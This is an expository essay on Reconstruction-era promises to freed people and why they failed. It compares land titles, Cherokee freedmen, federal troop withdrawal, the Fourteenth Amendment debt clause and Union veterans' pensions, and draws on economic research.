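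The government had about 38,000 acres for this purpose, enough for 1,900 plots. If the 40,000 settlers lived in families of five, there was less than one plot for every four families. Only about 1,400 people took up the offer, according to Milestone Documents.

### The plots that owners could not reclaim

The land near Beaufort had a different legal history. Its planters fled when the Union navy arrived in November 1861. The following year Congress taxed land in the rebel districts and let officials sell it if the owner did not pay. The government bought many of the plantations at these sales. In September 1863 Lincoln told the tax commissioners to sell some of this land to black families, in plots of up to 20 acres.

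By November 1867 the heads of 1,980 black families in Beaufort had paid $31,000 for 19,040 acres, or just under 10 acres each at about $1.63 an acre. Johnson's circular did not affect them, because a pardon could return land the government was only holding, but not land it had acquired title to and then sold. Congress confirmed the sales to black families in the 1866 law.

The courts upheld such purchases too. Robert Smalls, who had escaped from slavery, bought a house in Beaufort that the government had taken for unpaid tax. A man who claimed it through a pre-war owner sued him, and in *De Treville v. Smalls* (1878) the Supreme Court ruled for Smalls. Sherman's settlers could not have used this defense, because the order that gave them the land had left the title unsettled.

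This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the period offers, because the two groups lived on the same coast, under the same president, and both faced rival claims from planters who had fled or were absent. The comparison is imperfect because the buyers around Beaufort had lived under Union protection for longer and had some money. But savings alone would probably not have helped a family on Edisto, since the committee offered to pay and Johnson still returned the land. Providing title was also slower and covered less land. Sherman's officers settled 40,000 people in about five months, while the sales in Beaufort covered about 4% as much land.

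### The Southern Homestead Act

The Southern Homestead Act of June 1866 opened public land in Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi to settlers for a $5 fee, on the same principle as the Homestead Act of 1862. The federal government already owned this land, so Congress did not need to take it from anyone. The land made up about a third of the five states, but most of it was poor. A settler who completed a claim would receive a proper title.

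Few freed people applied for homesteads. Miller (2010), in *Free Land and Black Property Ownership*, reports that about 4,000 of the 11,633 applicants by October 1869 were black. Even if each applied for a family of five, those families made up under 2% of the black population of these states. Applicants had to go in person to a land office, usually in the state capital, and Mississippi had no office until August 1868. The maps were often out of date or missing, so many people had to hire surveyors. Freed people received a month's food and transport to the site, but no seed, tools or animals, and the harvests of 1866 and 1867 failed. Hostile white neighbours put others off. So many homesteads failed that Howard began to advise freed people against applying.

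About 3,000 of the 4,000 black applicants were in Florida, where officials had promised food to black homesteaders who fenced at least ten acres by April 1868. That July Congress decided to close the Bureau in Florida, which in effect ended the food, and many of the farms failed. By the time Congress repealed the whole act in 1876, the programme had gone ten years without the money it needed, and there was little left to reverse.

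### Freed people in the Cherokee Nation

The economist Melinda Miller studied the Cherokee Nation, in what is now Oklahoma, because former slaves there had received both land and some help in using it. The Cherokee had kept black slaves and joined the Confederacy. In an 1866 treaty, the United States made them accept their former slaves as citizens, with the right to claim any unused land in the Nation.

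Miller compares the gap between black and other households in the Cherokee Nation with the same gap in the South. If the two gaps were similar before the war, and if the Cherokee did not grant land out of goodwill towards black people, the difference between the gaps afterwards should show the effect of the land policy. Both assumptions are plausible. Slaves could own almost nothing in either place, and livestock was worth about $123 per person in the Nation and $119 in the South. No Cherokee faction had wanted to make the freed slaves full citizens, and the Nation agreed to it because it had lost the war.

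In 1880, 67.8% of black male household heads in the Cherokee Nation owned a farm, compared with 70.4% of other male household heads, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. Miller estimates that the figures in the South were 12.3% and 52.1%, a gap of 39.8 points. Black people in the Cherokee Nation were also better off than black southerners in absolute terms.

| | Black people in the Cherokee Nation | Black people in the South |
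|---|---|---|
| Male household heads who owned a farm, 1880 | 68% | 12% |
| Average acres owned by farmers, 1880 | 24.7 | 9.4 |
| Adults who were literate, 1900 | 54% | 37% |
| Adults whose household head owned the home, 1900 | 77% | 24% |

Miller (2022), in *Forty Acres and (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality*, reports that black adults in the Nation were at first less literate than black southerners but had overtaken them by 1900. Within the Nation, children of the richest black families of 1880 were more likely to learn to read than children of the poorest.

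Farmers in the Nation also invested for the long term. According to Turtle Talk's *Cherokee Freedmen, 40 Acres, and a Mule*, which summarises an early version of the study, 60% of black farmers there had planted peach and apple trees by 1880, compared with 5% of black landowners in the South. These trees take three to seven years to bear fruit, so a family would plant them only if it expected to stay. The southerners in this comparison also owned their land, so ownership can't explain the difference. Owners in the South may have felt less safe.

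The study cannot separate the effect of land from the effect of the other help the Cherokee freed people received. The federal government gave them tools and seed, and General John Sanborn and his assistants stopped others from driving them off their claims. Miller also left 157 people out of the group she followed to 1900 because officials had doubted their citizenship, and they may have been among the poorest. The Nation also had plenty of unused land, while most good land in the South already had an owner.

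The Cherokee freed people did not hold their land in fee simple either. The Nation owned the land, and citizens had the right to use what they had fenced, sell it to other citizens, borrow against it and leave it to their children. The freed people's right was more secure than that of Sherman's settlers because every other citizen held the same right, so challenging it as a form of ownership would have meant challenging every Cherokee farm.

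The United States had also promised freed slaves land that it demanded from the Cherokee, though it would not demand land from the planters of Georgia. The Cherokee had little chance of getting the terms changed because they had no votes in Congress and no president anxious to bring them back into the Union.

### Whether a firm title would have lasted

A sceptic could answer that a deed would only have delayed the loss. White southerners had other ways to take a farm, including violence, debts secured on the land, and taxes the owner could not pay. These became easier to use after federal troops left and black men lost the vote.

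The Sea Islands seem to support this. O'Malley and Carr write that by the 1920s, the plots black families had kept there averaged only two to four acres, and the people were poor. But the original buyers in Beaufort had averaged less than 10 acres. If a family divided 10 acres equally among three or four heirs, each would have about three, so inheritance could explain the shrinkage without any seizures. Title had protected the land from the planters, but three acres was too little to support a family.

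Black property in the South grew over these years. Miller cites the economist Robert Higgs's figures from Georgia tax returns, which put black people's total property at 1/36 of white people's in 1880, 1/23 in 1900 and 1/16 in 1910. If white southerners had routinely taken black-owned farms, this ratio should have fallen. Some of Sherman's settlers became landowners in other ways. Jim Hutchinson lost the 40 acres he had received on Edisto, but his great-great-granddaughter lives on land he passed down, according to WNYC's *40 Acres and a Lie Part 1*.

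These owners are an imperfect guide to what would have happened to Sherman's settlers. They mostly bought small plots one at a time from willing sellers, whereas dividing the best plantations on the coast among thousands of families would have provoked much more resistance. The Cherokee case is closer, because the Nation had to admit a whole group of people whom many of its citizens resented. In 1885 black witnesses told a Senate committee about unfair trials, poor schools and trouble voting, and there were complaints of violence. Yet the share of black male household heads in the Nation who owned farms rose from just over two-thirds in 1880 to more than 80% by 1900, according to Miller's History News Network article *Cherokee Nation Policies after the Civil War Show that Reparations Work*.

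The objection is right that a deed is worth little if nobody will enforce it, but that does not explain the losses of 1865 and 1866. A presidential order took the coastal settlers' farms within about a year, before debts or taxes could have ruined many of them, while families with tax-sale titles kept their land despite the same order. Even a title that lasted only one generation would have brought lasting benefits. Black families in the Cherokee Nation used income from their land to send their children to school, and no later government could take that schooling away.

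## Legal rights without the power to enforce them

The black families who bought land at Beaufort kept it because the courts upheld their titles. Black men's right to vote had an even firmer legal basis in the Fifteenth Amendment, yet by the early 1900s most black men in the South could not use it. The federal government had stopped protecting black voters, and their opponents still had land, money and guns.

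Economists distinguish legal power from actual power. Legal (de jure) power, such as a vote or a seat in a legislature, comes from law and office. Actual (de facto) power comes from wealth, weapons, connections or the ability to organise. On election day in 1875, a black sharecropper, who farmed a landlord's field in return for part of the crop, had the same legal power as the landlord. But the landlord could evict him, refuse him credit or ride to the polls with armed friends.

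### How an elite can make up for lost legal power

*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006; final version 2008) models this kind of case. In their 2000 model, the poor gained power permanently once they won the vote, but here the two sides fight over power again in every period, whether or not the poor can vote.

A few landowners face a large number of workers. Whichever side wins a period decides how employers set wages now, and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. If the workers win, landowners have to compete for labour and wages are high. If the landowners win, they pay only what a worker could earn without them, and keep the difference. The landowners win if

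φZ ≥ ω + η

where Z is what they spend together on lobbying, bribes or armed men, and φ is how much power each unit of spending buys. The workers' own actual power, ω, goes up and down unpredictably. There are too many workers to pay into a common fund, because each would leave it to the others, whereas a landowner who is one of ten can see that his own money matters. The last term, η, is the extra power that democracy gives the workers. It is zero in a dictatorship.

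Suppose there are ten landowners and each unit of spending buys one unit of power. In a dictatorship, each spends 5 units, or 50 in all, and they win four periods out of five. Then the workers get the vote, which gives them 20 more units of power. The landowners would win less often if they still spent 50, so each spends 7. With 70 in all, they again win four periods out of five.

The landowners stop there because each one spends until another unit would raise the chance of winning by just enough to cover its cost. Winning is worth the same to them in a democracy, and spending the extra 20 restores their earlier odds. Workers are therefore no more likely to get high wages than before they could vote, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance.

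The exact match depends on convenient assumptions, as they acknowledge. The vote has to add a fixed amount, η, to the workers' power, and money and violence have to work as well in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If someone polices the polls, money and violence work less well in a democracy (φ is lower), the landowners make up only part of what they lost, and the vote does raise wages on average. Oddly, strengthening the vote by half-measures makes the landowners fight harder in the model, because a larger η gives them more to lose if democracy survives. They may give up only if η is very large, and democracy then becomes permanent.

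In another version, the political system is harder to change than the rules of the labour market. Elections can then continue for decades while landowners choose the economic rules. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. It fits the South, where states could not repeal the Fifteenth Amendment but could write their own laws on tenancy, vagrancy and schools.

### The federal retreat

During Reconstruction, the federal government policed the polls. Congress created the Department of Justice in 1870 and, through the Enforcement Acts of 1870 and 1871, made it a federal crime to keep people from voting by force or threats. Prosecutors used these acts to break the Ku Klux Klan.

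However, the government was already reducing its capacity to enforce these laws. *Was freedom road a dead end?* (Frieden, Grossman and Lowery, 2026) reports that the number of federal troops in the South fell from about 40,000 at the end of the war to 11,000 by the end of 1869. The Freedmen's Bureau lost most of its funding at the start of 1869 and closed in 1872, the same year Congress restored political rights to most former Confederates who had lost them. The army had about 200 posts in the South in 1871 and about 70 by 1876, according to *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, a Broadstreet blog post on research by Chacón, Jensen and Yntiso.

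Texas shows how an elite could turn one election victory into lasting control. *The Long Shadow of Slavery* (Bellani, Hager and Maurer, 2022) describes how Republicans won the legislature in elections under federal protection and created a state police force and a board of education. The Democrats campaigned against taxes and won both houses in 1872. They abolished the state police and the racially integrated militia companies, and redrew the districts to make it harder for black candidates to win. They also barred illiterate people from juries, which helped landlords in lawsuits against tenants. At the next election, no soldiers or state police protected voters, black turnout fell, and the Democrats also won the governorship. They then strengthened landlords' claims on tenants' crops and all but abolished the state school system.

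After the bargain over the 1876 election, President Hayes withdrew the soldiers protecting the Republican governments of South Carolina and Louisiana, the last two in the South, and Democrats took control of both states. The Supreme Court made it harder for later presidents to reverse this. In *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), it threw out the convictions of white men who had taken part in a massacre of black men at Colfax, Louisiana, partly because the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states, not private people. In *United States v. Reese*, decided the same day, it struck down two sections of the Enforcement Act of 1870 because Congress had not confined them to racial discrimination. In 1883 the Court overturned the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which had banned discrimination in hotels, theatres and trains, and in 1896 it allowed states to segregate black and white passengers.

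Democrats wrote many of the poll taxes and literacy tests of the 1890s and early 1900s into new state constitutions. The Fifteenth Amendment stopped them from explicitly excluding black voters, so the rules also shut out many poor white men. Naidu estimates in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* that these measures cut turnout by 8% to 22%.

*Rule by Violence, Rule by Law* suggests why the laws came so long after the violence. Politicians who want to keep people from voting rely on scattered violence while outsiders can still block discriminatory laws, and turn to the law once that constraint weakens. In 1875, a southern state that openly wrote black voters out of its constitution might have provoked Congress to intervene, but by 1900 that risk was small.

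### Whether the old elite fought harder

According to the 2008 model, people like the planters keep their actual power after losing legal power, and they work harder at using it. The evidence for the first claim is strong.

Land was the most obvious source of that power, and most planters had kept theirs or got it back. But planter families also recovered where they had lost a great deal. In an article for the University of Chicago blog ProMarket, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson compare slaveholders with equally rich southerners who had invested less in slaves. The slaveholders were poorer by 1870, but by 1880 their sons were doing just as well as the other sons. Sons of rich families also recovered on the coast that General Sherman had set aside for freed slaves and along his army's route through Georgia, where rich households had lost up to 40% more than those in neighbouring counties. The sons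 had married into other rich families and moved into white-collar jobs, which suggests that connections mattered more than property. They had caught up only with other southerners, and rich northern families stayed ahead until about 1900.

Former slaveholders stayed in politics too. One former slave said that the South had fallen into the hands of "the very men who held us as slaves". During the war, nearly every member of the Texas legislature came from a slave-owning family. That share fell during Reconstruction, though never below 30%, and was about half in 1900. On key votes, these members were more likely than others in their own party to oppose black education and protection for black voters, and to support poll taxes.

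It is harder to show that the planters made a greater effort than before. Bellani, Hager and Maurer (2026), in *The Civil War Reduced Slave Owners' Economic Power*, try to do this using committee seats in six state legislatures from 1850 to 1880. Four states had allowed slavery (Alabama, Florida, Virginia and Kentucky) and two had not (New York and Wisconsin). Committees controlled which bills moved forward, so the number of committees a member sat on is a rough measure of influence. In the southern states, the study compares members from slave-owning families with other members. In the northern states, it compares members from the richest quarter of property owners with the rest.

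After abolition, members from slave-owning families gained about 1.2 committee seats relative to their colleagues, a large gain given that the average member had about five. Bellani and her co-authors conclude that the old elite made up for its economic losses with political influence, and that nothing comparable happened in the North. But their estimate for the North, about 0.7 seats, is also positive and statistically significant.

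| | Wealthy or slave-owning members against others, before the war | Change during the war | Change after abolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four slave states | −0.2 seats | +1.9 | +1.2 (standard error 0.43) |
| New York and Wisconsin | −0.6 seats | +0.4 | +0.7 (standard error 0.32) |

The two changes after abolition differ by about 0.55 seats, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.54, so chance could easily have produced it. Part of the southern gain may therefore come from something that was happening in legislatures everywhere. The southern gain was also largest during the war, before slavery had ended, which weakens the case that abolition caused it. On the other hand, the rich northerners only caught up with their colleagues, whereas the former slaveholders pulled ahead of theirs by about one seat. However, the count includes ceremonial committees. The study is good evidence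 that former slaveholders did not lose influence in these legislatures, but weak evidence that abolition increased it.

Violence is a clearer measure of the landowners' effort. In *Whitelashing*, Logan (2019) found that an extra dollar of county tax per head raised the likelihood of a violent attack on a black politician by more than 25%. Taxes then fell most in the counties where these attacks took place. Local taxes were almost entirely property taxes, so this fits the model's prediction that landowners would fight harder the more they stood to gain.

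Testa and Williams (2026), in *Political Foundations of Racial Violence in the Post-Reconstruction South*, compared counties where the Democrats narrowly lost the presidential vote between 1880 and 1900 with counties where they narrowly won it. Lynchings of black people were nearly twice as likely over the next four years where the party had lost. These counties should be alike in most other ways, which makes this evidence more convincing than the committee figures. The defeats did not change who held local office, so the violence seems to have been a reaction to the warning that the party could lose power. Newspapers close to the Democratic Party also printed more about alleged black crime after the party lost, and lynch mobs often cited such accusations.

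Only landowners resist in the model, so it leaves out many of the people who did the fighting. Chyn, Haggag and Stuart (2024) point out in *Inequality and Racial Backlash* that poorer white people may also have opposed black progress because it threatened their place in the social order. If so, breaking up the plantations would have weakened the resistance but not ended it.

### What federal enforcement achieved

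Chacón and Jensen (2018), in *Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation*, found that black southerners did better near federal soldiers and lost ground when the soldiers left, as we would expect if federal force made the difference. Occupied counties with many black voters levied higher taxes than similar counties without troops, and cut them more sharply after the troops left. Occupied counties also elected more black politicians and had fewer political murders. The research that Broadstreet describes uses the closing of army posts, many of which shut simply because Congress had shrunk the occupation. It found that nearby troops made the election of black state legislators more likely.

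To find out whether any of this improved people's lives, Frieden and his co-authors compare about 850 southern counties by how many soldiers could readily reach each one and whether it had a Freedmen's Bureau office. In 1880, three years after Reconstruction ended, black people were better off in the counties with a stronger federal presence.

| Black southerners in 1880 | Average county | With a Bureau office | With a larger garrison (by one standard deviation, about 80 soldiers) |
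|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 6 to 16 in school | 20.7% | +2.4 points | +1.2 points |
| Men in higher-status jobs | 6.3% | +2.8 points | +0.8 points |
| Men working as farm labourers | 34.5% | −4.2 points | −1.2 points |

The differences in schooling are modest, but the differences in jobs are large for the time. A Bureau office, a larger garrison and a stronger Republican vote were together associated with an increase of nearly two-thirds in the share of black men in higher-status work. Taxes probably explain part of the link. Counties that voted Republican in 1870 had local tax rates about a third higher, and counties with higher taxes had more black children in school.

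Frieden and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot treat the location of troops and offices as random. Larger garrisons went to counties with larger black populations, and the Bureau usually chose accessible administrative centres. A county town on a railway would probably have had more schools and skilled jobs even without a Bureau office. Frieden and colleagues control for each county's population, the black share of it and its location, but other factors may also have drawn the army or the Bureau there.

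They also conclude that federal protection did less in cotton country, where planters were strongest. Black people did fare worse there. In 1900, for instance, the rate of black farm ownership was 4.8 percentage points lower in a county one standard deviation more suited to cotton. But the main regressions include cotton as a separate factor, so they show that black people in cotton counties were worse off in general, which isn't quite evidence that soldiers and Bureau offices helped them less.

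Chyn and colleagues account for where Bureau offices were located by matching counties that had them with counties without them that had similar populations and transport before the war. An office raised black voter registration by nearly 14 percentage points, more than doubled the number of black local officeholders, and raised the Republican share of the 1868 presidential vote by 5 points. By the late 1880s the effect on voting had disappeared. Counties with offices also had more lynchings and more attacks on black schools, and in the twentieth century their rates of racial violence were almost twice those of the matched counties. An earlier version of the study also found lower economic mobility in these counties, which is hard to reconcile with lasting progress.

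Violence was worse where the Bureau had been, while political murders were rarer where the army was. These are different measures from different studies, but the 2008 model offers a way to reconcile them. Bureau agents helped freed people register and organise, which raised η and gave their opponents more reason to fight. Soldiers lowered φ by making fighting less likely to work. A government that helps people register and organise without also protecting them may leave them more exposed to violence.

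### Why enforcement ended

White southerners' violence is the most familiar explanation for the reversal of black political gains after the Civil War. The economic historian Gavin Wright writes that intimidation in the 1870s, and then legal disfranchisement between 1890 and 1910, crushed those gains. But the Klan was also very violent before 1871, and federal prosecutors and troops stopped it. Violence succeeded in 1875 because there was less federal enforcement to stop it.

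A second explanation, that northern voters lost interest after the Panic of 1873, can account only for the later part of the retreat. Most of the troops had left by 1869, and the Bureau had closed and the Democrats had won the Texas legislature before the panic began. The depression that began with this financial crisis sped up the retreat, and once the Democrats had won the elections of 1874, Congress was also unlikely to pay for more protection.

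*Killing Reconstruction*, an essay on the history site Bunk, also blames the North but dates the change to 1871. That spring, workers took over the government of Paris and formed the Paris Commune, and American newspapers ran many alarming reports sent over a new telegraph cable from Europe. According to the essay, northerners began to see black voters in South Carolina as a similar threat, poor people who would vote themselves other people's property. This fits the early date of the retreat better. However, newspaper stories are better evidence of what editors thought would sell than of why Congress closed army posts.

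The Supreme Court's decisions help explain why Democrats kept control of the southern states, but not how they regained it. Democrats had already regained most of those states by March 1876, when the Court decided *Cruikshank* and *Reese*. The rulings left federal prosecutors with weaker laws, and the Court later accepted the new state constitutions.

The evidence best supports federal withdrawal as the main cause of the reversal. Black representation and local taxes rose and fell with the presence of federal soldiers, and Wright notes that black registration in the targeted areas jumped almost overnight when the federal government intervened again with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. But violence contributed to the withdrawal, because each attack made protection more expensive for northern taxpayers, who gained little from it. Black southerners did benefit, but they could punish a president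 for withdrawing soldiers only by voting, and they needed those soldiers to vote safely.

### What could not be taken back

Southern Democrats also tried to reverse the gains in education by cutting school budgets and, in some places, outlawing taxes for education. White attackers burned more than 600 black schools, according to the American Economic Association's *The long-term impacts of Reconstruction-era education* (2025), a summary of a study by Jones and Schmick. Naidu estimates that disfranchisement reduced the number of teachers per child in black schools by 10% to 23%, with no significant effect on white schools. He also estimates that black workers lost 15% or more of their annual income, while landowners gained about 12%.

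But, as in the Cherokee Nation, children who had already been to school kept what they had learned. Jones and Schmick compare black children who grew up near many teachers of freed people with those who had fewer nearby, with white children in the same places, and with children of other ages. By 1900, the men who had more opportunity to go to school were 10 percentage points more likely to be literate, and their jobs ranked about 8% higher on a scale based on typical earnings. Many had moved up from farm labour to tenant farming, which required them to keep accounts and understand contracts. Their sons also had better jobs in 1920, when most black men in the South could no longer vote.

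Frieden and his co-authors find a similar pattern across counties. Where black school attendance in 1870 was one standard deviation higher, the share of black men in higher-status jobs in 1910 was 1.9 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 8.3%, and the link was still there in 1940. Black farm ownership in 1910 was also 3.5 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 40.5%. These counties may have had other lasting advantages, but Jones and Schmick's comparison of children of different ages in the same places makes it less likely that such advantages explain the whole pattern.

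Opponents could take back whatever someone had to keep providing, such as protection at every election or a school budget every year. Literacy lasted because people who had learned to read didn't need to be taught again. Farm ownership was less secure than literacy but more secure than these services, because owners still depended on the courts. Black farmers in 1900 were more likely to own their farms where the army had stationed more troops a generation earlier.

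Schooling was worth less, though, where the law closed off the jobs it could lead to. *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress after Slavery* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2024) follows black families through the censuses from 1850 to 1940. Families who were free before the Civil War stayed well ahead of families enslaved until it ended, mainly because most of the families freed later lived in the states with the strictest Jim Crow laws, the segregation and voting laws that followed Reconstruction.

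## Promises from the same war that were kept

As the federal government gave up on protecting black voters, it kept other promises from the same war. It repaid the people who had lent the Union money, paid pensions to Union veterans, and gave settlers farms in the West. Largely the same Republican politicians had made these promises and the ones to freed people, so neither the war nor the party can explain why the promises to freed people failed. The main differences were who received the money or land and who paid for it.

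### The debts that Congress wrote into the Constitution

The Fourteenth Amendment is best known for making freed slaves citizens. Its fourth section provides that the validity of the public debt, including debts for soldiers' pensions and bounties (payments for enlisting), "shall not be questioned". It also forbids the federal government and the states to pay Confederate debts or to compensate anyone for the loss of a slave.

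The first draft of Section Four dealt only with Confederate debts, according to *The Legislative History of Section Four of the Fourteenth Amendment* (JB, 2011). Senator Jacob Howard of Michigan feared that foreigners who had bought Confederate bonds would lobby Congress for years to get their money back. Senator Benjamin Wade of Ohio replied that the Union's promises were in danger too. Former rebels would soon return to Congress, he said, and with their northern sympathisers they might repudiate the Union debt and stop the pensions of wounded soldiers and widows. Wade wanted to put pensions beyond "the power of wavering majorities in Congress", and he expected this to make investors trust the government more.

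Wade was describing a commitment problem. His remedy was entrenchment, making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. A majority in Congress can repeal a law, but amending the Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.

Section 4 was probably not what saved the bonds. *Debating the Public Debt in 1866 (and 2023)* (Graber, 2023) shows that both parties already agreed that the government must pay. Andrew Rogers, a Democrat who fiercely opposed the amendment, proposed a resolution to pay the debt "to the utmost farthing". The parties disagreed only about whether to tax the interest.

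The agreement weakened within two years. The Union had paid for part of the war with paper money, and by 1868 a paper dollar was worth about 70 cents in gold. The Democratic platform that year called for repaying bonds in paper unless the law specified coin, which would have reduced the value of the debt without questioning its validity. The Republicans' election victory settled the matter in the bondholders' favor, and in March 1869 Congress pledged to pay in coin or its equivalent.

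In 1933 Congress cancelled the promise to repay government bonds in gold. In the Gold Clause Cases of 1935, which the Heritage Foundation's *Debts Incurred During Rebellion* discusses, the Supreme Court read Section 4 as covering public obligations in general and ruled that Congress had exceeded its power. But it awarded the bondholder nothing because he had not shown that he had lost any purchasing power.

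Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment did not protect anyone's land. Congress passed the amendment in June 1866, and the following month it largely gave up trying to keep Sherman's settlers on their farms. In March 1867 Thaddeus Stevens, the leading Radical Republican in the House, introduced a bill to give freed people 40 acres each from confiscated estates, with full title after ten years, but Congress did not pass it.

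### How pensions came to take two-fifths of the budget

In July 1862, while the Union still needed volunteers, Congress promised a pension to any soldier disabled in the line of duty, and to the widows and orphans of the dead. An enlisted man could get at most $8 a month. By the mid-1870s there were fewer new claims, and a reforming commissioner, John Bentley, made claims harder to win. Between 1876 and 1880 the share of first-time claims his office approved fell from 67% to 47%.

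Congress expanded Union veterans' pensions rather than cutting them back. Until 1879, a veteran who applied late received payments only from the date of approval. The Arrears Act of that year gave him a lump sum covering the payments he had missed since leaving the army. In 1890 Congress dropped the requirement that a disability come from the war, and in 1907 it made old age itself a qualification.

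Wilson (2010) puts pensions at 41.6% of federal spending in 1893, the peak year. Nearly a million pensioners received $157 million that year, according to Bunk's *The Gilded Age Roots of American Austerity*. The share was so high partly because the government did little else, as these figures imply a total budget of about $380 million. By 1910 about 28% of all elderly American men were drawing one of these pensions. Spending began to fall substantially only when the pensioners died, according to Reason's 1996 review of a book by the political scientist Theda Skocpol. The last of them, a veteran's daughter named Irene Triplett, was receiving $73.13 a month when she died in 2020.

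The veterans got far more than Congress had promised them in 1862. Skocpol (1996), in *The Politics of American Social Policy, Past and Future*, explains this by votes, organisation and money. After Reconstruction the two parties were almost evenly matched in the East and Midwest, where many veterans lived. Thousands of veterans' clubs belonged to the Grand Army of the Republic, which lobbied for pensions. The Republicans' high import tariffs brought in more money than the government could find uses for. Northern manufacturers favoured these tariffs, while pensions pleased the northern farmers and small towns that gained little from them.

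Politicians acted as if pensions won votes. During the 1884 campaign the commissioner of pensions, a Republican, told his clerks to reject nobody until after the election and to deal first with claims from Ohio and Indiana, two closely fought states. The Republicans still lost the presidency. In the Congress of 1885 to 1887, according to Reason, 55% of the bills the Senate passed were private bills granting pensions to people the Pension Bureau had turned down. President Grover Cleveland, a Democrat, vetoed a general bill for disabled veterans in 1887, and Wilson thinks the resulting anger contributed significantly to his defeat the next year. Cleveland won the popular vote but lost Indiana, a state with tens of thousands of veterans, by fewer than 2,500 votes.

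Confederate veterans got no federal pensions, so southern states paid them pensions of their own. These states spent a larger share of their budgets on pensions after elections in which Republicans or third parties had gained votes. Gratitude to veterans can explain why the states paid pensions, but not why they spent more after those elections.

### Whether the policy made the lobby

A constituency here means the organised people who gain from a pledge and can punish politicians who undo it. Policy feedback is the process by which a policy creates its own supporters or opponents and so changes later politics. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes two ways this happens. A policy can give people resources and incentives, such as money to defend or a reason to join a group. It can also change how people understand their position, for instance by leading them to see a payment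 as something they have earned.

Veterans' pensions did both. They also created business for claim agents, who helped veterans apply and took a fee if the claim succeeded. One agent, George Lemon, founded a newspaper in 1877 that campaigned for the Arrears Act and advertised his services. The Act then gave every veteran with an old injury a reason to apply.

Pierson adds that a policy can prompt its opponents to organise. Reconstruction created hundreds of thousands of black voters who had good reason to defend it, but it also gave white Democrats a reason to organise against them, and the Democrats won.

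The pensions may have been partly a result of veterans organising, rather than the cause of it. The GAR dates from 1866, and by 1868 it had almost 3,000 local posts. But Congress had passed the original pension law in 1862, before there were any Union veterans' clubs to demand it. The GAR then shrank during the depression of the 1870s, and Wilson puts its membership at only 31,016 in 1878. In 1889, ten years after the Arrears Act, it had 397,974 members.

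This sequence is suggestive, but the GAR could also have grown because the economy was recovering and ageing veterans missed their old comrades. By 1890 the influence clearly ran in both directions, because a large GAR was pressing for the law that would add still more pensioners. The bondholders support the objection better, because they were rich and well connected before the government borrowed from them and needed no policy to give them influence. Pierson himself wrote that nobody knew how common such feedback effects were, because scholars had mostly collected persuasive examples.

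Whether the organisation or the payments came first matters most to someone designing a new pledge. An existing lobby can protect a promise, whatever brought it together. But a pledge to people who have no organisation will last only if the payments give them a reason to organise. The GAR is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that this can happen.

### Pensions without votes

Black veterans had the same legal right to a pension as white veterans. Wilson compared about 35,600 white soldiers with 5,900 black soldiers to see what each group actually received.

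| Share of first applications approved | White veterans | Black veterans |
|---|---|---|
| 1879–1889, illness on army record | 73% | 31% |
| 1879–1889, no wound or illness on record | 68% | 28% |
| 1890–1906, illness on army record | 70% | 45% |
| 1890–1906, no wound or illness on record | 73% | 43% |

Part of the gap came from missing hospital records, because army officers had sent sick black soldiers to hospital less often than white ones. Prejudice also mattered. Wilson estimates that the Pension Bureau approved 80% of white claims and 69% of comparable black claims for hernias, which a doctor could see. For chronic diarrhoea, where the doctor had to take the applicant's word, the estimates were 77% and 35%.

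Wilson also notes that neither party had much reason to use pensions to court black voters. The regional pattern fits this. After 1890 the approval rate for black applicants rose mainly in the North, where they could still vote freely, and was only 36% in the South. White Union veterans in the South did worse too, with their approval rate falling by 10 percentage points at a time when Republicans had little hope of winning southern states. Hostile local doctors may also have played a part, so the pattern doesn't prove that party incentives were the cause. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Civil War Pensions*, the GAR campaigned for black veterans to get pensions on the same terms as white veterans, but this evidently did not close the gap.

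Former slaves who had not served in the army also asked for pensions. *No Pensions for Ex-Slaves* (Perry, 2010) describes how their movement modelled its demands on the veterans' system. Its bills would have paid people aged 70 or over $500 at once and $15 a month for life, with smaller amounts for younger people, down to $4 a month for those under 50. The largest organisation, the National Ex-Slave Mutual Relief, Bounty and Pension Association, dates from 1897. It claimed hundreds of thousands of members, which would make it similar in size to the GAR. One of its leaders was Callie House, a widowed laundress in Nashville who had been born a slave.

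The government treated the association as a criminal enterprise. In 1899 the Post Office accused it of fraud, without solid evidence, and banned it from receiving mail or cashing money orders. A Post Office official wrote that the pension bill had never had "the remotest prospect" of becoming law. The Pension Bureau sent examiners to the movement's meetings. In 1915 the association sued the Treasury for $68 million, the amount the government had collected from a cotton tax in the 1860s, arguing that slaves had grown the cotton. The courts ruled that the government was immune from the suit. In 1917 an all-white jury convicted House of mail fraud, although there was no evidence that she had profited from the movement, and she spent most of a year in prison.

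Congress never promised these pensions, so this was not a reversal. But the case shows what a large organisation could achieve when most of its members couldn't vote. The movement grew while southern states were shutting black men out of elections, and House could not have voted for Congress in Tennessee anyway, because she was a woman.

Cost was also an obstacle. Perry cites an estimate that 21% of black Americans in 1899, or about 1.9 million people, had been born into slavery. Even at the lowest rate of $4 a month, their pensions would have cost about $89 million a year, and the lump sums and higher rates for the old would have added a good deal. But Congress was already spending more than that on veterans. White voters regarded veterans as the men who had saved the country, whereas a pension for slavery would have meant admitting a wrong. It is hard to separate this prejudice from black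 southerners' lack of votes, since prejudice was the reason they had lost them.

### Free farms, and whose land they were

The Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers 160 acres of public land for a small fee. Anyone who lived on the land and farmed it for five years received full title. The Act eventually transferred 270 million acres (CSIS, *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, 2026), more than a tenth of the land in the United States. The CSIS paper calls for an "AI Homestead" to spread ownership in the same way. Once settlers had title, the government could not easily have taken the farms back, because it would have had to fight farmers in court one by one, and farmers across the West had votes.

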